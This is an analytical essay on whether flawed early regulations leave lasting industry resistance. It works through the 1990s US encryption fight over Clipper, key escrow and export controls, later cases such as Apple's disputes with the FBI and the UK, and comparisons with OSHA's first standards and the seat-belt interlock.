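Microsoft and RSA Data Security, which sold the RSA public-key system, led the opposition. The two companies became partners in 1991. Soon afterwards, according to Jarvis and Martin, RSA's chief executive Jim Bidzos spent a day with Bill Gates planning how to overturn the encryption rules, and Gates sent him to lobbyists with good access to Clinton's inner circle. Bidzos later also used the lobbyists of companies that licensed RSA's technology and needed looser rules to sell it abroad. In late 1997 he raised the matter with Clinton at a Democratic fundraising event. By Bidzos's account, Clinton told him that his argument was the better one but that the heads of the CIA, the NSA and the FBI were all urging caution.

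Baker said that Microsoft lobbied mostly through trade associations and was very supportive of digital civil liberties groups. One such group, the Center for Democracy and Technology, which Jarvis and Martin describe as industry-funded, coordinated the 1997 report in which Abelson, Blaze and others set out the risks of key recovery. The funding doesn't make the cryptographers wrong, but because companies were helping the critics to be heard, it is hard to say how much of the outcome to credit to technical criticism and how much to industry. Jim Dempsey, who worked at the center, said the report "stopped the government from saying we know what we're doing. Trust us." Of the interviewees, he came closest to describing a loss of faith in the government's competence.

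The companies had a lot to lose. Walker (1993), head of the security firm Trusted Information Systems, told Congress that American companies held 75 percent of the world market for packaged software and that most earned 35 to 40 percent of their revenue from exports. The Software Publishers Association, which represented more than a thousand companies, made the 1993 count that found more foreign encryption products than American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used DES, which American companies could not freely export.

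That count proved that foreign customers had alternatives, but not that they were switching to them, and the industry knew this. In November 1993, Boolootian circulated an appeal, *NEED STATISTICS ON LOST CRYPTO SALES*, for figures on sales that American firms had actually lost. The Commerce Department and the NSA then studied the market themselves. They found that the quality of foreign products varied greatly and that some did not give the protection they advertised, according to a press release in EPIC's *Commerce Report on Crypto Availability* (1996). The National Research Council observed that foreigners were still buying American software in 1996, although they knew its encryption was weak, because they liked everything else about it.

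Better evidence for the industry's case came in 1998, when an advisory committee to the President, quoted by Jarvis and Martin, found that business customers treated strong encryption as "a checklist item, and its absence is a deal breaker". American firms had begun pairing their programs with encryption from foreign suppliers, and companies in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel had gained business as a result.

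But these losses came from the export limits. The industry mostly asserted, rather than showed, that foreigners would also refuse a strong product with escrowed keys. Baker thought foreign customers might have bought a compromise, such as a product for Turkey whose keys were held there and released on the order of a Turkish court. He complained that nobody looked closely at the industry's claim. Dempsey, on the other side of the debate, conceded that "whether that argument was true or not", it became almost impossible to overcome.

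### A tainted idea

The National Research Council's study carried weight with both sides, partly because of who wrote it. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members held security clearances, and according to Nextgov's *NRC report urges shift in info security policies* (1996), the members included a retired deputy director of the NSA. The cleared members concluded that the country could debate encryption policy sensibly without classified information. This undercut any official who claimed that critics would think differently if they knew the secrets.

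The National Research Council committee recommended that no law should bar any form of encryption inside the United States and that companies should be able to export 56-bit DES easily. It disagreed with industry on some points. It wanted, in effect, to relax export controls "but not eliminate" them, and to make exporters give the government their source code in confidence. It also advised the government to try escrow on its own communications first.

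The same study contains the best evidence from the time that an early mistake had damaged a later proposal. The National Research Council described how officials had developed Clipper out of public view, "sprung" it on industry through an announcement in the New York Times, and then adopted the standard despite hostile public comments. In 1995, after about a year of little contact with industry, officials produced the 64-bit escrow proposal. The committee wrote that the result was "a tainting of escrowed encryption" that made it hard to discuss the idea on its merits.

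This supports the second and third steps of the claim, at least over three years, because people formed a bad opinion of the regulator and carried it over to the next proposal. But the committee blamed secrecy and poor consultation, not a technical error. Officials who understood cryptography perfectly could have caused the same reaction by handling the announcement the same way. The committee also gave a commercial reason for resistance. It thought responsible companies would make some allowances for law enforcement, but could not be expected to do so willingly when the government's demands were far out of line with the market.

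### The offer of October 1996

On 12 July 1996 the White House announced a revised plan in which private companies would hold the keys and users could recover their own. Officials now called it "key recovery" and avoided the word "escrow". McConnell told Jarvis and Martin that officials marketed it as something everybody would want, because people lose their keys.

On 1 October 1996, Gore added an inducement to develop key recovery by letting companies export 56-bit encryption for two years (Office of the Vice President, *Statement of the Vice President*, 1996). After a single government review of its product, a company had to file a plan with milestones for its work on key recovery. Its licence lasted six months and could be renewed if it met the milestones. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length. The Federal Register (1996) published the rule, which took effect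 on 30 December.

Gore's office called the plan "broadly consistent" with the National Research Council's advice, but EPIC pointed out that the council had recommended against government promotion of escrow. The plan did allow exports at the key length the council recommended, 56 bits, but it made them conditional on key recovery, which the council had not done. Senator Leahy (1996) objected that companies would have to show the government their business plans and develop key recovery whether or not their customers wanted it.

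Eleven companies and user organisations nevertheless announced an alliance to develop key recovery the day after Gore's statement. Business Wire's *High-Tech Leaders Join Forces to Enable International Strong Encryption* (1996) lists IBM, Apple, Hewlett-Packard, Sun, the delivery company UPS and, more surprisingly, RSA. "Export controls are a fact of life," RSA's Bidzos said. An announcement copied in *KRA_gak* (1996) reported 29 new members by 12 December, and the alliance eventually had more than fifty members. By the following June, more than a dozen companies had received the easier export terms, according to Washington Technology (1997). The Federal Register (1998) shows that Boeing and Fujitsu were among the companies that joined as late as July 1998, after the policy had supposedly ended.

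The large software companies, including Microsoft, stayed out of the key recovery alliance. A Hewlett-Packard manager said in Washington Technology's *Encryption Alliance Supports Key Recovery Technology* (1996) that hardware makers had supported the government's position more than software makers had. Robert Rarog of Digital Equipment, a computer manufacturer, said that if a Swiss customer wanted a network linking it to South America, Digital could sell it everything except the security, and such customers often took the whole project elsewhere. An exportable product with key recovery could therefore save Digital a very large sale. A software publisher had less to gain, because its customers could download strong encryption without key recovery from the internet.

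Hardware and software companies responded differently, roughly according to what they sold, as the interest explanation predicts. Both had been through the same Clipper episode and were dealing with the same officials, so if distrust had decided how they responded, they should have responded alike.

Individual cases support this. Walker (1994) told Congress that he opposed Clipper, yet two years later his company was a founding member of the alliance. By then it had a commercial key recovery system to sell. Netscape and Oracle announced in 1995 that they would support Fortezza, an escrow card for computers and the successor to the prototype in which Blaze had found the flaw. The National Research Council reports that the NSA was seeking 750,000 of the cards. The well-known flaw did not deter either company from supporting a product with such a large customer.

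### How much trust cooperation required

A company could join the alliance even if it thought badly of the policy and the people behind it, because it got permission to export immediately in return for promises about later products. Jarvis and Martin could not establish how many companies meant to keep those promises. Bidzos recalled that some members wanted to help and others just didn't want to say no to the government. In September 1997, while RSA was still associated with the alliance, he wrote in the New York Times that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to "all of our personal and professional lives".

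The trade associations were more openly hostile. The Business Software Alliance (1996), whose members included Microsoft and Apple, wrote to Gore on 2 December that the administration had backtracked since October. It said that without a radical change the new policy would fail "just like its predecessor Clipper efforts". Tech Monitor reported that when the final rules came out at the end of the month, the alliance called them "Clipper III" and said it would seek legislation instead.

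The name shows how a failed first rule can hurt the next one, since it let opponents condemn a complicated licensing scheme in two words. But the new rules did resemble the old plan, because both used export permission to promote products that the government could have opened. The association had also called the October announcement a step in the right direction, so it had probably not given up on the administration because of Clipper. In December it was angry about what officials had done since October.

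Its detailed complaints were also mostly about money and practicality. It argued, as Abelson and colleagues would the next year, that customers had little use for recovering live communications. It objected to milestones set by the government, and it wanted companies to be able to keep servicing the 56-bit products they had already sold once the two years were over. Businesses also did not want the government to have any role in deciding who could hold the keys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a briefing for Congress. This wider objection is harder to classify because it could reflect distrust of officials or a wish to keep control of a product and its customers.

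### Distrust among the buyers

The industry's argument about foreign markets would not have held if every large economy had required escrow, because American products would then have had no special disadvantage. The administration therefore sought support in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which then had 29 member countries. France supported the American position, and so did Britain until a new Labour government backed away from it in 1997. Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it on civil liberties grounds.

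The OECD's guidelines, published that spring, did not endorse key escrow. In October the European Commission rejected it outright, warning that people who feared monitoring might prefer to stay offline. Dempsey and Rotenberg both told Jarvis and Martin that the OECD's position had been particularly influential in Washington. Their testimony is somewhat more convincing because they brought this up although none of the listed questions was about foreign governments.

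The two explanations are harder to separate here, because companies expected escrow to hurt sales by making foreigners distrust a product that the American government could open. Nelson, a former White House official who worked on the policy, recalls in The Hill's *Clinton, clipper and crypto* that the secrecy of the algorithm made people suspect "a back door to the back door" for spying on foreign communications wholesale. By his account, these suspicions limited the market to the US government. AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its encrypting telephone devices by early 1996, but only some had a Clipper chip, and the government was the main buyer of the Clipper-only model.

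This distrust mattered a great deal, but it was not the kind the claim describes, in which companies learn from an earlier rule to doubt a regulator's competence. A Swiss bank would have disliked American agencies holding its keys even if it had never dealt with the Commerce Department. Fixing the Clipper chip's flaw would not have reassured the bank, because the fix would have given those agencies more reliable access. Publishing the algorithm might have removed the suspicion of a hidden weakness, but the agencies would still have had their openly announced access. For an American company, its customers' distrust was one of the ways the rule hurt its business.

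Domestic distrust of key escrow also had older causes than bad technical rules. Clint Brooks, who developed the escrow concept at the NSA, later blamed "deliberate misinformation" by its opponents. In *NSA's Clint Brooks retrospective on key escrow*, Gilmore replies that the opponents were pointing to real precedents. The NSA had once intercepted telegrams entering and leaving the country, the Nixon White House had spied on its political opponents, and the FBI's COINTELPRO programme had wiretapped and smeared lawful protest movements. People who remembered those abuses had reason to oppose escrowed keys even if they trusted the NSA's technical skill.

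### What the interviews leave out

The eleven interviewees are a small sample of those involved, and they include nobody from Microsoft or the FBI, no member of Congress and no foreign customer. Much of the account of Microsoft's lobbying comes from Baker, who had been on the other side. The interviewees were also describing events more than twenty years old. Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that classification rules may have constrained the former officials and that everyone had a reputation to defend. Lobbyists have a reason to say that lobbying worked, and a former official may find it more comfortable to say that he gave way to protect American industry than that his plan was never workable.

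McConnell's testimony is still strong evidence, because he helped run the policy and had little to gain by crediting the companies that opposed it. But his testimony is about why the government stopped. A company could have fought escrow in 1996 purely to protect its exports and still come away with a low opinion of the NSA that affected its dealings with Washington for years. The interviewer asked about the policy's legacy and whether key escrow could happen today, but did not ask whether the dispute had changed how much companies trusted their regulators.

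## How long resistance lasted in encryption policy

By 2000 the government had abandoned key escrow and lifted most limits on encryption exports, so American companies had little left to resist. But when the FBI began asking for access to encrypted phones in 2014, it met much the same opposition as the Clipper chip had. Companies may have objected because they still distrusted the government after the 1990s, or they may have had newer reasons. The old fight also left court rulings, products that people relied on, and campaign groups with lawyers on staff. Any of these could weaken a later rule even if nobody in the industry remembered Clipper.

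### The people who stayed

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) was about three years old when the government announced Clipper. In February 1995 it took on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. Two of the lawyers on his 1999 court filing, Cohn, Tien and colleagues' *Appellee's Response to Petition for Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc*, later ran the organisation. Shari Steele became executive director in 2000, and Cindy Cohn took over in 2015.

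EPIC had similar continuity. Its head, Marc Rotenberg, was one of the lawyers on a brief that Fong, Nunziato and colleagues (1996) filed in a related suit by Philip Karn, an engineer. Rotenberg still led EPIC twenty years later, when it filed a brief supporting Apple against the FBI.

Matt Blaze was also still arguing against government access in 2020. At a conference panel described in Duo's *Experts Worry Crypto War Two May Go the Other Way*, he said the NSA was "really, really good" at designing encryption systems and had still missed a small error in Clipper. His argument is that designing such a system is too hard even for competent people.

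Researchers who helped the government could face criticism or exclusion. Dorothy Denning "took a huge amount of heat" for supporting Clipper, and Foley wrote in 2019 that security researchers working with the FBI on alternatives to back doors were essentially shunned.

Outside this circle, people remembered much less. Foley quotes Ross Anderson, a computer security expert who helped write the 1997 report on key recovery. In 2015, shortly after a think-tank session, Anderson said that the lawyers who made up most of the audience "had forgotten all the arguments from the crypto wars". Experts had to teach them again, as they had twenty years earlier. The people who did remember were also mostly campaigners and academics, while the claim about lasting resistance concerns companies.

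### What the courts decided about code

Bernstein, Karn and the law professor Peter Junger all challenged the requirement to get a licence before exporting encryption source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Putting source code on the internet counted as exporting it.

In 1994 the State Department told Karn that he could freely export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which had source code printed in the back, but that a disk containing the same code was a "defense article" and needed a licence. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what counted as a defence article, and that the rule did not violate freedom of speech because it was neutral about the content of the code. He applied a test that the Supreme Court had used in a case about draft-card burning.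 It allows the government to restrict conduct that expresses an idea if the government has an important reason unrelated to the idea and restricts no more than it needs to.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel disagreed a few weeks later in Bernstein's case, ruling that source code was speech. In December 1996 she held the licensing system unconstitutional as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. According to Jarvis and Martin, she objected that the system set no deadline for decisions and provided no review by a court.

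Junger won the most durable ruling, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the judges said that courts must also consider what the code does, and that national security can outweigh the right to publish it. They did not decide whether it outweighed that right in Junger's case.

| Case | Who won on the speech question | How the case ended | What still binds other courts |
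|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | Bernstein, in the district court (1996 and 1997) and before an appeals panel (1999) | The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion in 1999, and the district court dismissed the case in 2003 | Nothing |
| Karn | The government, in the district court (1996) | Karn let the case lapse after the rules changed in 2000 | Nothing |
| Junger | The government in the district court (1998), then Junger on appeal (2000) | The appeals court sent the case back for a judge to consider the new rules | Source code is protected speech, in federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |

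The government avoided a final defeat partly by changing the rules while the cases were under way. After it moved encryption to the Commerce Department's list in November 1996, the appeals court in *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997) returned the case to the lower court without deciding it. The 2000 rules had the same effect on Bernstein's and Junger's cases. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a law professor's blog post, calls this "strategic amelioration".

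The litigation probably did more to end the export controls than to end key escrow, which the White House had given up earlier. According to the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999), the appeals panel in Bernstein's case found in May 1999 that the controls on source code were unconstitutional and could not be separated from those on other encryption products, which put the whole system at risk. In September the White House announced that it would lift most of the controls. Two weeks later, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but they never did.

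Later courts have generally accepted that code can be speech while still allowing the government to regulate its effects. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. A company can cite these rulings to challenge a new rule, but it may still lose. The rulings also limit officials whether or not companies trust them, so a rule weakened by these limits is not evidence of lasting distrust.

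The plaintiffs reacted differently to the end of the old rules. Karn stopped litigating, writing in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted". Bernstein continued his case for nearly three years, until a government lawyer assured the court that officials would not enforce several parts of the new rules. When the judge dismissed the case, Bernstein said he hoped the government would keep its promises and that he would be back if it didn't.

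### Before the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. The disclosures gave companies a powerful new reason to distrust the government. Companies' behavior between 2000 and 2013 is therefore a better test of whether distrust from the 1990s had lasted than their behavior afterward.

Politicians seemed wary of reopening the dispute. Two days after the September 2001 attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for a law giving the government access to encrypted messages, but he dropped the idea within weeks. Congress passed the Patriot Act that October without any such requirement, even though it was more willing to expand surveillance than it had been in decades. In 2010 the Obama administration prepared a bill requiring internet services to be able to carry out wiretaps, but never sent it to Congress.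 Foley argues that the earlier debates had eliminated most of the FBI's practical options. This is some of the best evidence that the first fight weakened later policy, but officials could have held back because they had learned that such proposals would lose, whether or not companies distrusted them.

RSA had led the campaign against escrow, but its later behaviour suggests that its resistance did not last. In 2004 the company made Dual EC, an algorithm the NSA had promoted, the default random number generator in one of its encryption products. Keys are made from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen Dual EC's constants might be able to predict its output, but RSA kept the algorithm as the default until September 2013. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million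 to use it.

RSA denied that it had ever agreed to weaken its products. It said that in 2004 the NSA had "a trusted role in the community-wide effort to strengthen, not weaken, encryption". RSA had an obvious motive for saying this, since it would look better if it had been deceived than if it had been bribed. But on either account, the best-known corporate opponent of Clipper was working with the NSA, which was behind Clipper, less than ten years after the policy ended. By then RSA had a different owner and Jim Bidzos was no longer its chief executive, so the people who resented the NSA may have left.

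AT&T cooperated with the government both before and after 2000. It agreed to put the Clipper chip in its telephone device. In documents published in 2015, the NSA praised the company's "extreme willingness to help" with later surveillance of internet traffic. The campaign group EFF, which had opposed escrow, sued AT&T in 2006 over its part in warrantless surveillance.

Other allegations of cooperation are harder to interpret. Snowden's documents described a programme called PRISM, through which the NSA obtained data from Microsoft, Google, Apple and other companies. The companies denied early reports that the agency had direct access to their servers, and said they handed over data only when the law required it. In 2014 an official oversight board largely supported their account. It described a system in which the government sent identifiers, such as email addresses, and companies had to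 produce the matching messages. Yahoo had challenged its orders in a secret court and lost in 2008, after the government sought fines of $250,000 a day. PRISM therefore doesn't prove that these companies trusted the NSA. The evidence of trust is stronger for RSA and AT&T because their alleged cooperation went beyond obeying an order.

### A new cause of distrust

The Snowden documents also showed that the NSA had secretly tapped links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres while the companies were already answering legal demands for data. In December 2013 Google, Facebook, Yahoo, Twitter and Apple jointly called for limits on surveillance. The Nation's *The Internet Giants Oppose Surveillance* describes this as the first joint political statement by the big internet companies.

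Facebook was founded in 2004 and Twitter in 2006, so neither had needed a licence under the 1990s rules or been asked to hold escrowed keys. Both still joined the older companies in resisting. They could have picked up the earlier distrust from engineers or lawyers who had dealt with those rules, but the new disclosures gave them enough reason to resist without it.

Snowden's disclosures also threatened the companies' revenue. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud computing companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years as foreign customers went elsewhere. The industry had made a similar argument against escrow, and in 2013 distrust and cost again pushed companies in the same direction.

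The two periods are partly connected. Foley notes that the NSA gave up public lobbying for regulation and turned to less open methods, and the New York Times reported in 2013 that the agency had secretly pursued what it had failed to win openly in the 1990s. On this account, the defeat of Clipper helped produce the secret programmes, and their exposure produced much of the distrust that followed. That distrust would be a lasting effect of the first fight, but it would not come from the industry's memory of a foolish rule. It would also depend on the agency's choice to respond to defeat with secret programmes.

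### Encryption by default, and Apple against the FBI

In the 1990s a person who wanted strong encryption usually had to find a program such as PGP and learn to use it. By 2014 Apple was designing iPhones so that the owner's passcode protected most of the data and Apple could not read it on a locked phone. In 2016 WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption for about a billion users, so that only the people in a conversation could read its messages. Jan Koum, who co-founded the company in 2009, attributed the decision partly to his childhood in the Soviet Union, where people could not speak freely, and his strong distrust of surveillance did not come from Clipper.

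Default encryption made the government's task harder. In 1995 an official could refuse an export licence for a product that foreigners didn't have yet. Twenty years later the government would have had to take protection away from people who already used it. At the 2020 panel reported by Duo, Blaze said his side had been asking for a change in the 1990s and was now defending the status quo. The dispute also affected far more people, since anyone with a modern phone could lose protection.

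In *Surveillance Intermediaries*, law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes how companies that stand between the police and people's data can resist surveillance. They can insist on full legal process and do the minimum the law requires (proceduralism), fight demands in court (litigiousness), design products that make surveillance harder (technological unilateralism), or try to turn legislators and the public against it (policy mobilisation). He attributes this resistance to financial and ideological incentives, neither of which depends on companies remembering an earlier bad rule. He argues that lawsuits and public campaigns can strengthen democratic control of surveillance, but that a company that redesigns its product can prevent the government from using powers it lawfully has.

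Apple did all these things in its dispute with the FBI. In February 2016 a court ordered it to help open an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses at the passcode. The FBI wanted Apple to write software that would remove this limit and let a computer enter guesses. Each guess took about 80 milliseconds, so a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes.

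Apple refused. Its lawyers argued, among other things, that an order to write code was an order to speak, and they cited the rulings in Junger's and Bernstein's cases. The 1990s fight clearly helped Apple resist, but no court ruled on the argument. The government withdrew its request in March because someone else had found a way into the phone.

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, mentioned neither Clipper nor Snowden in his public letter about the order. He credited the FBI with good intentions and warned that the software could be used on other phones. The Justice Department told the court that Apple seemed to be protecting its business model and brand. Foley recounts that James Comey, the FBI's director, had already called encryption "a business model question" in 2015. Both sides chose their words for the public, so Apple's earlier conduct is more informative. In 1996, when memories of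 Clipper were fresh, Apple joined the key recovery alliance. If those memories explained its later resistance, it should have resisted most then. By 2016, Apple was selling phones partly on their privacy and had been through the Snowden disclosures.

Most requests never became disputes like this one. In early 2017 Facebook, Google and Twitter gave the American government at least some data in response to about 80 percent of its requests, according to *Technology Developments in the Law* (2018), a Harvard Law Review survey. Apple had also given the FBI data from the San Bernardino attacker's online backups. Companies resisted most when a demand threatened the security of the product for all their customers.

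The FBI gave its critics more to criticize in 2018, when it admitted that it had overstated how many phones it couldn't open. It had claimed nearly 7,800, but the Washington Post reported that the real figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

### The British order to Apple

Britain's response to the Snowden disclosures suggests that distrust does not always weaken later rules. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) describes how lawsuits that followed the disclosures led the British government to acknowledge surveillance powers it had kept secret. Parliament then put such powers on a clearer legal footing in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Act lets a minister give a company a "technical capability notice" requiring it to maintain the ability to carry out warrants, which can include removing encryption it has applied. The company cannot reveal the notice without permission,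 but it can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance cases.

Australia passed a law on access to encrypted data in 2018. Before it passed, critics said that mathematics made safe access impossible, and the prime minister replied that "the only law that applies in Australia is the law of Australia". The American government dealt with many of the same companies after the same disclosures but got no comparable law. Companies' distrust of government cannot by itself explain the difference. The industry had more political influence in the United States, and the American government also faced constitutional limits on regulating speech.

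In early 2025 the British government used a notice to demand access to data protected by Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to most iCloud data on users' devices. According to the first reports, the notice covered users worldwide. Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain that February and challenged the notice before the tribunal. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes a separate complaint that the campaign group, Liberty and two individuals filed in March. One of the individuals, Ben Wizner, is an American lawyer who has represented Snowden.

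American pressure seems to have influenced the British government more than Apple's lawsuit did. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' data. The American government was now opposing something close to what it had promoted at home in 1993. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September and that, according to two senior British figures, the Americans were no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new demand covers only British users. Apple filed a second claim in July 2026, after the tribunal dismissed the first because circumstances had changed.

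On 19 November 2026 three tribunal judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), confirmed that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice. They rejected the government's argument that admitting this would damage national security. The tribunal has not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear the question in the first half of 2027. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a community news report, explains that Apple disputes that the law lets ministers regulate the security services a company offers its customers. New users in Britain still cannot turn on Advanced Data Protection, and Apple has said that existing users will have to turn it off, but has set no deadline.

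Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the British government maintains Apple has helped police and intelligence agencies for years and that the notice only requires it to keep the ability to do so. He also observes that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the setting. Apple is therefore resisting in court while no longer offering the disputed product in Britain.

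Apple went back to court over the narrower order, although that order should harm it less because it no longer threatens customers outside Britain. On a simple version of the interest explanation, Apple should have resisted it less. Apple may have been defending a principle, or it may have feared that other governments would make similar demands if Britain succeeded. Its conduct in China suggests that its commitment to principle has limits. A local company operates iCloud in mainland China and stores users' data there, and Apple accepted this to comply with Chinese law. It is unlikely that Apple did so because it trusted Chinese officials more than British ones. It could withdraw one optional setting from Britain and continue selling phones there, but refusing China's terms would have put a much larger business at risk.

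## Flawed first rules in other industries

The encryption rules involved an intelligence agency, foreign customers and the right to free speech, so other industries may react differently to a bad first rule. Three American rules from the 1970s, on workplace safety, seat belts and genetic engineering, make a useful comparison. In each case, Congress or the regulator later had to cut back the original requirements.

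### Four thousand safety standards at once

In 1970 Congress passed the law that created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Businesses had argued that federal standards were unnecessary because they already followed voluntary ones written by trade associations and standards bodies. Congress responded by telling the agency to make those standards law. In EHS Today's *Seven Decades of Safety*, Bill Brogan, who joined OSHA soon after it opened, notes the irony that the agency then became known for enforcing trivial rules.

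OSHA had two years to adopt the standards and could leave out any that would not improve safety. According to *George Guenther Administration, 1971-1973*, part of an official U.S. Department of Labor history, OSHA adopted them all immediately and word for word, effective August 1971. There were more than 4,000 general standards. One, from the 1920s, called for toilet seats with a gap at the front, and another called for "retiring rooms" for women.

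The false belief in this case was that inspectors could enforce advice as if it were law. A factory's own safety engineer could ignore a guideline that made no sense there, but an inspector who found a violation had to cite the employer for it. Congress had let OSHA adopt the standards without the usual public comment, but the agency had to go through a full rule-making procedure to revoke even a mistaken one. It revoked more than 900 in 1978. The Federal Register for 24 October that year lists separate revocations for barrel-making, bakery and laundry machinery. In 1982 OSHA proposed revoking nearly 200 more provisions that had caused problems in enforcement, and the revocations followed in 1984 (OSHA, 1984). The agency was still removing outdated requirements in 1998 (OSHA, 1998).

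The standards gave OSHA a lasting reputation as a "nit picker", but companies' reactions varied. Many small businesses strongly opposed the agency. In spring 1972, a campaign centred in Wyoming flooded Congress with letters accusing inspectors of closing businesses and threatening owners with jail. OSHA officials said that some of the worst stories, including one about a public school ordered to close, were rumours. Members of Congress introduced more than 80 bills to limit the agency's powers. Congress voted twice that year to exempt small employers, and the exemptions failed only because President Nixon, for unrelated reasons, vetoed the spending bills containing them.

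Large companies were fairly tolerant at first. According to the official history, they were used to federal regulation and usually had safety programmes already, so the new law required less of them. This fits the interest explanation, since small firms dealt with the same agency and the same silly rules. But small firms also had more reason for distrust. A union official complained that OSHA had made special efforts to inform large corporations about the law but left out small ones, which may be why rumours spread so easily among small firms.

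Large companies joined the opposition in 1974, when inflation was high. The U.S. Department of Labor's *John Stender Administration, 1973-1975* describes a meeting at which Henry Ford II argued on grounds of cost, asking for a five-year delay in enforcing federal health and environmental standards so that companies could expand their plants. A Senate report the same year criticised OSHA for doing too little. It found that 98 percent of the violations OSHA recorded were "non serious", and that the agency had set only three new standards in three years.

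The events of 1977 are a better test of whether the distrust lasted. Eula Bingham, an occupational health scientist, took over an agency that three of President Carter's advisers called "the leading national symbol of over regulation". In May she and the labor secretary promised to concentrate on serious dangers, simplify the safety rules and help small employers, and she told inspectors to ignore violations that had nothing to do with safety or health. After six years of ridicule, the agency's critics were still willing to listen. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Eula Bingham Administration, 1977-1981* recounts that the Chamber of Commerce reported a generally positive response from business. A spokesman for the National Federation of Independent Businesses said that Bingham was "off to a good start".

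The goodwill did not last. Bingham set new standards for cotton dust, lead and benzene, and her inspectors imposed much larger fines. Attempts in Congress to limit OSHA's powers grew throughout her term and peaked in 1980, after the agency had revoked most of the ridiculed rules. Opposition therefore increased as the rules became better founded and more expensive, as the interest explanation predicts.

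One later rule did end up weaker. In 1979 Congress exempted employers with ten or fewer workers from safety inspections if their industry had a low injury rate. The exemption was for one year, but later spending laws renewed versions of it. Small firms had been asking for something similar since 1972, when OSHA's worst standards were new, so this case may fit all four steps of the claim. But they would probably have wanted an exemption from inspections even if the first standards had been sensible. Congress also still let OSHA inspect the same firms for health hazards, which suggests that Congress didn't consider the agency generally incompetent.

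This account comes largely from the official history that MacLaury (1984), the Labor Department's historian, wrote at the request of OSHA's head at the time. It is more reliable on votes and dates than on what business owners thought.

### The car that would not start

In the early 1970s many drivers did not wear seat belts. Federal safety officials planned to require that cars, from 1975, have protection that needed no action from the driver, such as air bags or automatic belts. For the two years before that, they let carmakers choose between automatic belts and an ignition interlock. The carmakers chose interlocks, according to lecture notes from the Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001).

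The interlock rule took effect on 15 August 1973. The National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004) explains that a car would start only if the driver was seated and had either latched the belt or pulled it out more than four inches. A warning sounded if the belt came undone during the trip. Officials hoped to defeat the two most common ways of silencing earlier buzzers, which were buckling the belt behind the seat and knotting it so it couldn't retract. The interlock therefore did not count a belt that someone had buckled before sitting down. The front passenger seat also had a sensor, and a dog or a bag of groceries could be heavy enough to stop the car from starting.

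The device made people safer, and surveys found that belt use was roughly twice as high in 1974 models as in 1973 models. But many owners hated it, and some disconnected it. Jerry Mashaw, who co-wrote a history of car safety regulation, has said that Congress received more letters about the interlock than about the Saturday Night Massacre, when Nixon had the Watergate special prosecutor fired. The officials' main mistake was to misjudge what drivers would put up with, much as Clipper's designers later misjudged what people would buy.

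Congress banned the requirement in October 1974, about fourteen months after it took effect. In his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments*, President Ford (1974) noted that more than 56,000 people had died on American roads the year before. The ban, still in the U.S. Code (2009), barred regulators from requiring an interlock or accepting one as a way to meet a safety standard. It also barred them from requiring a seat-belt buzzer that sounded beyond the first eight seconds after the driver turned the key.

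Congress lifted the limit on buzzers in 2012, after 38 years, and since then regulators have been able to accept an interlock if a manufacturer chooses to fit one. In November 2024, half a century after the original ban, *49 U.S.C. § 30124* still barred them from requiring one. Because a law stays in force until legislators vote to change it, the limits long outlasted the attitudes that produced them. By 2012, about 86 percent of Americans in front seats wore belts.

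The interlock may also have delayed air bags. The 1974 act let Congress veto any later standard that required something other than belts. In 1976 William Coleman, the transportation secretary, found that automatic protection was technically and economically feasible, but he suspended the plan to require it because he expected widespread public resistance. His successor restored the requirement the following year. Coleman's decision is good evidence for part of the claim, since a regulator held back a sound rule about two years after a flawed one had provoked a public backlash. But he was worried about drivers. The carmakers had chosen the interlock themselves, and their attitude to the regulator had little to do with his decision.

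### Strict rules for spliced genes

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that they might create a dangerous new germ, and in 1974 a group of them called for a pause in certain experiments. In February 1975 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed on principles for resuming the work safely.

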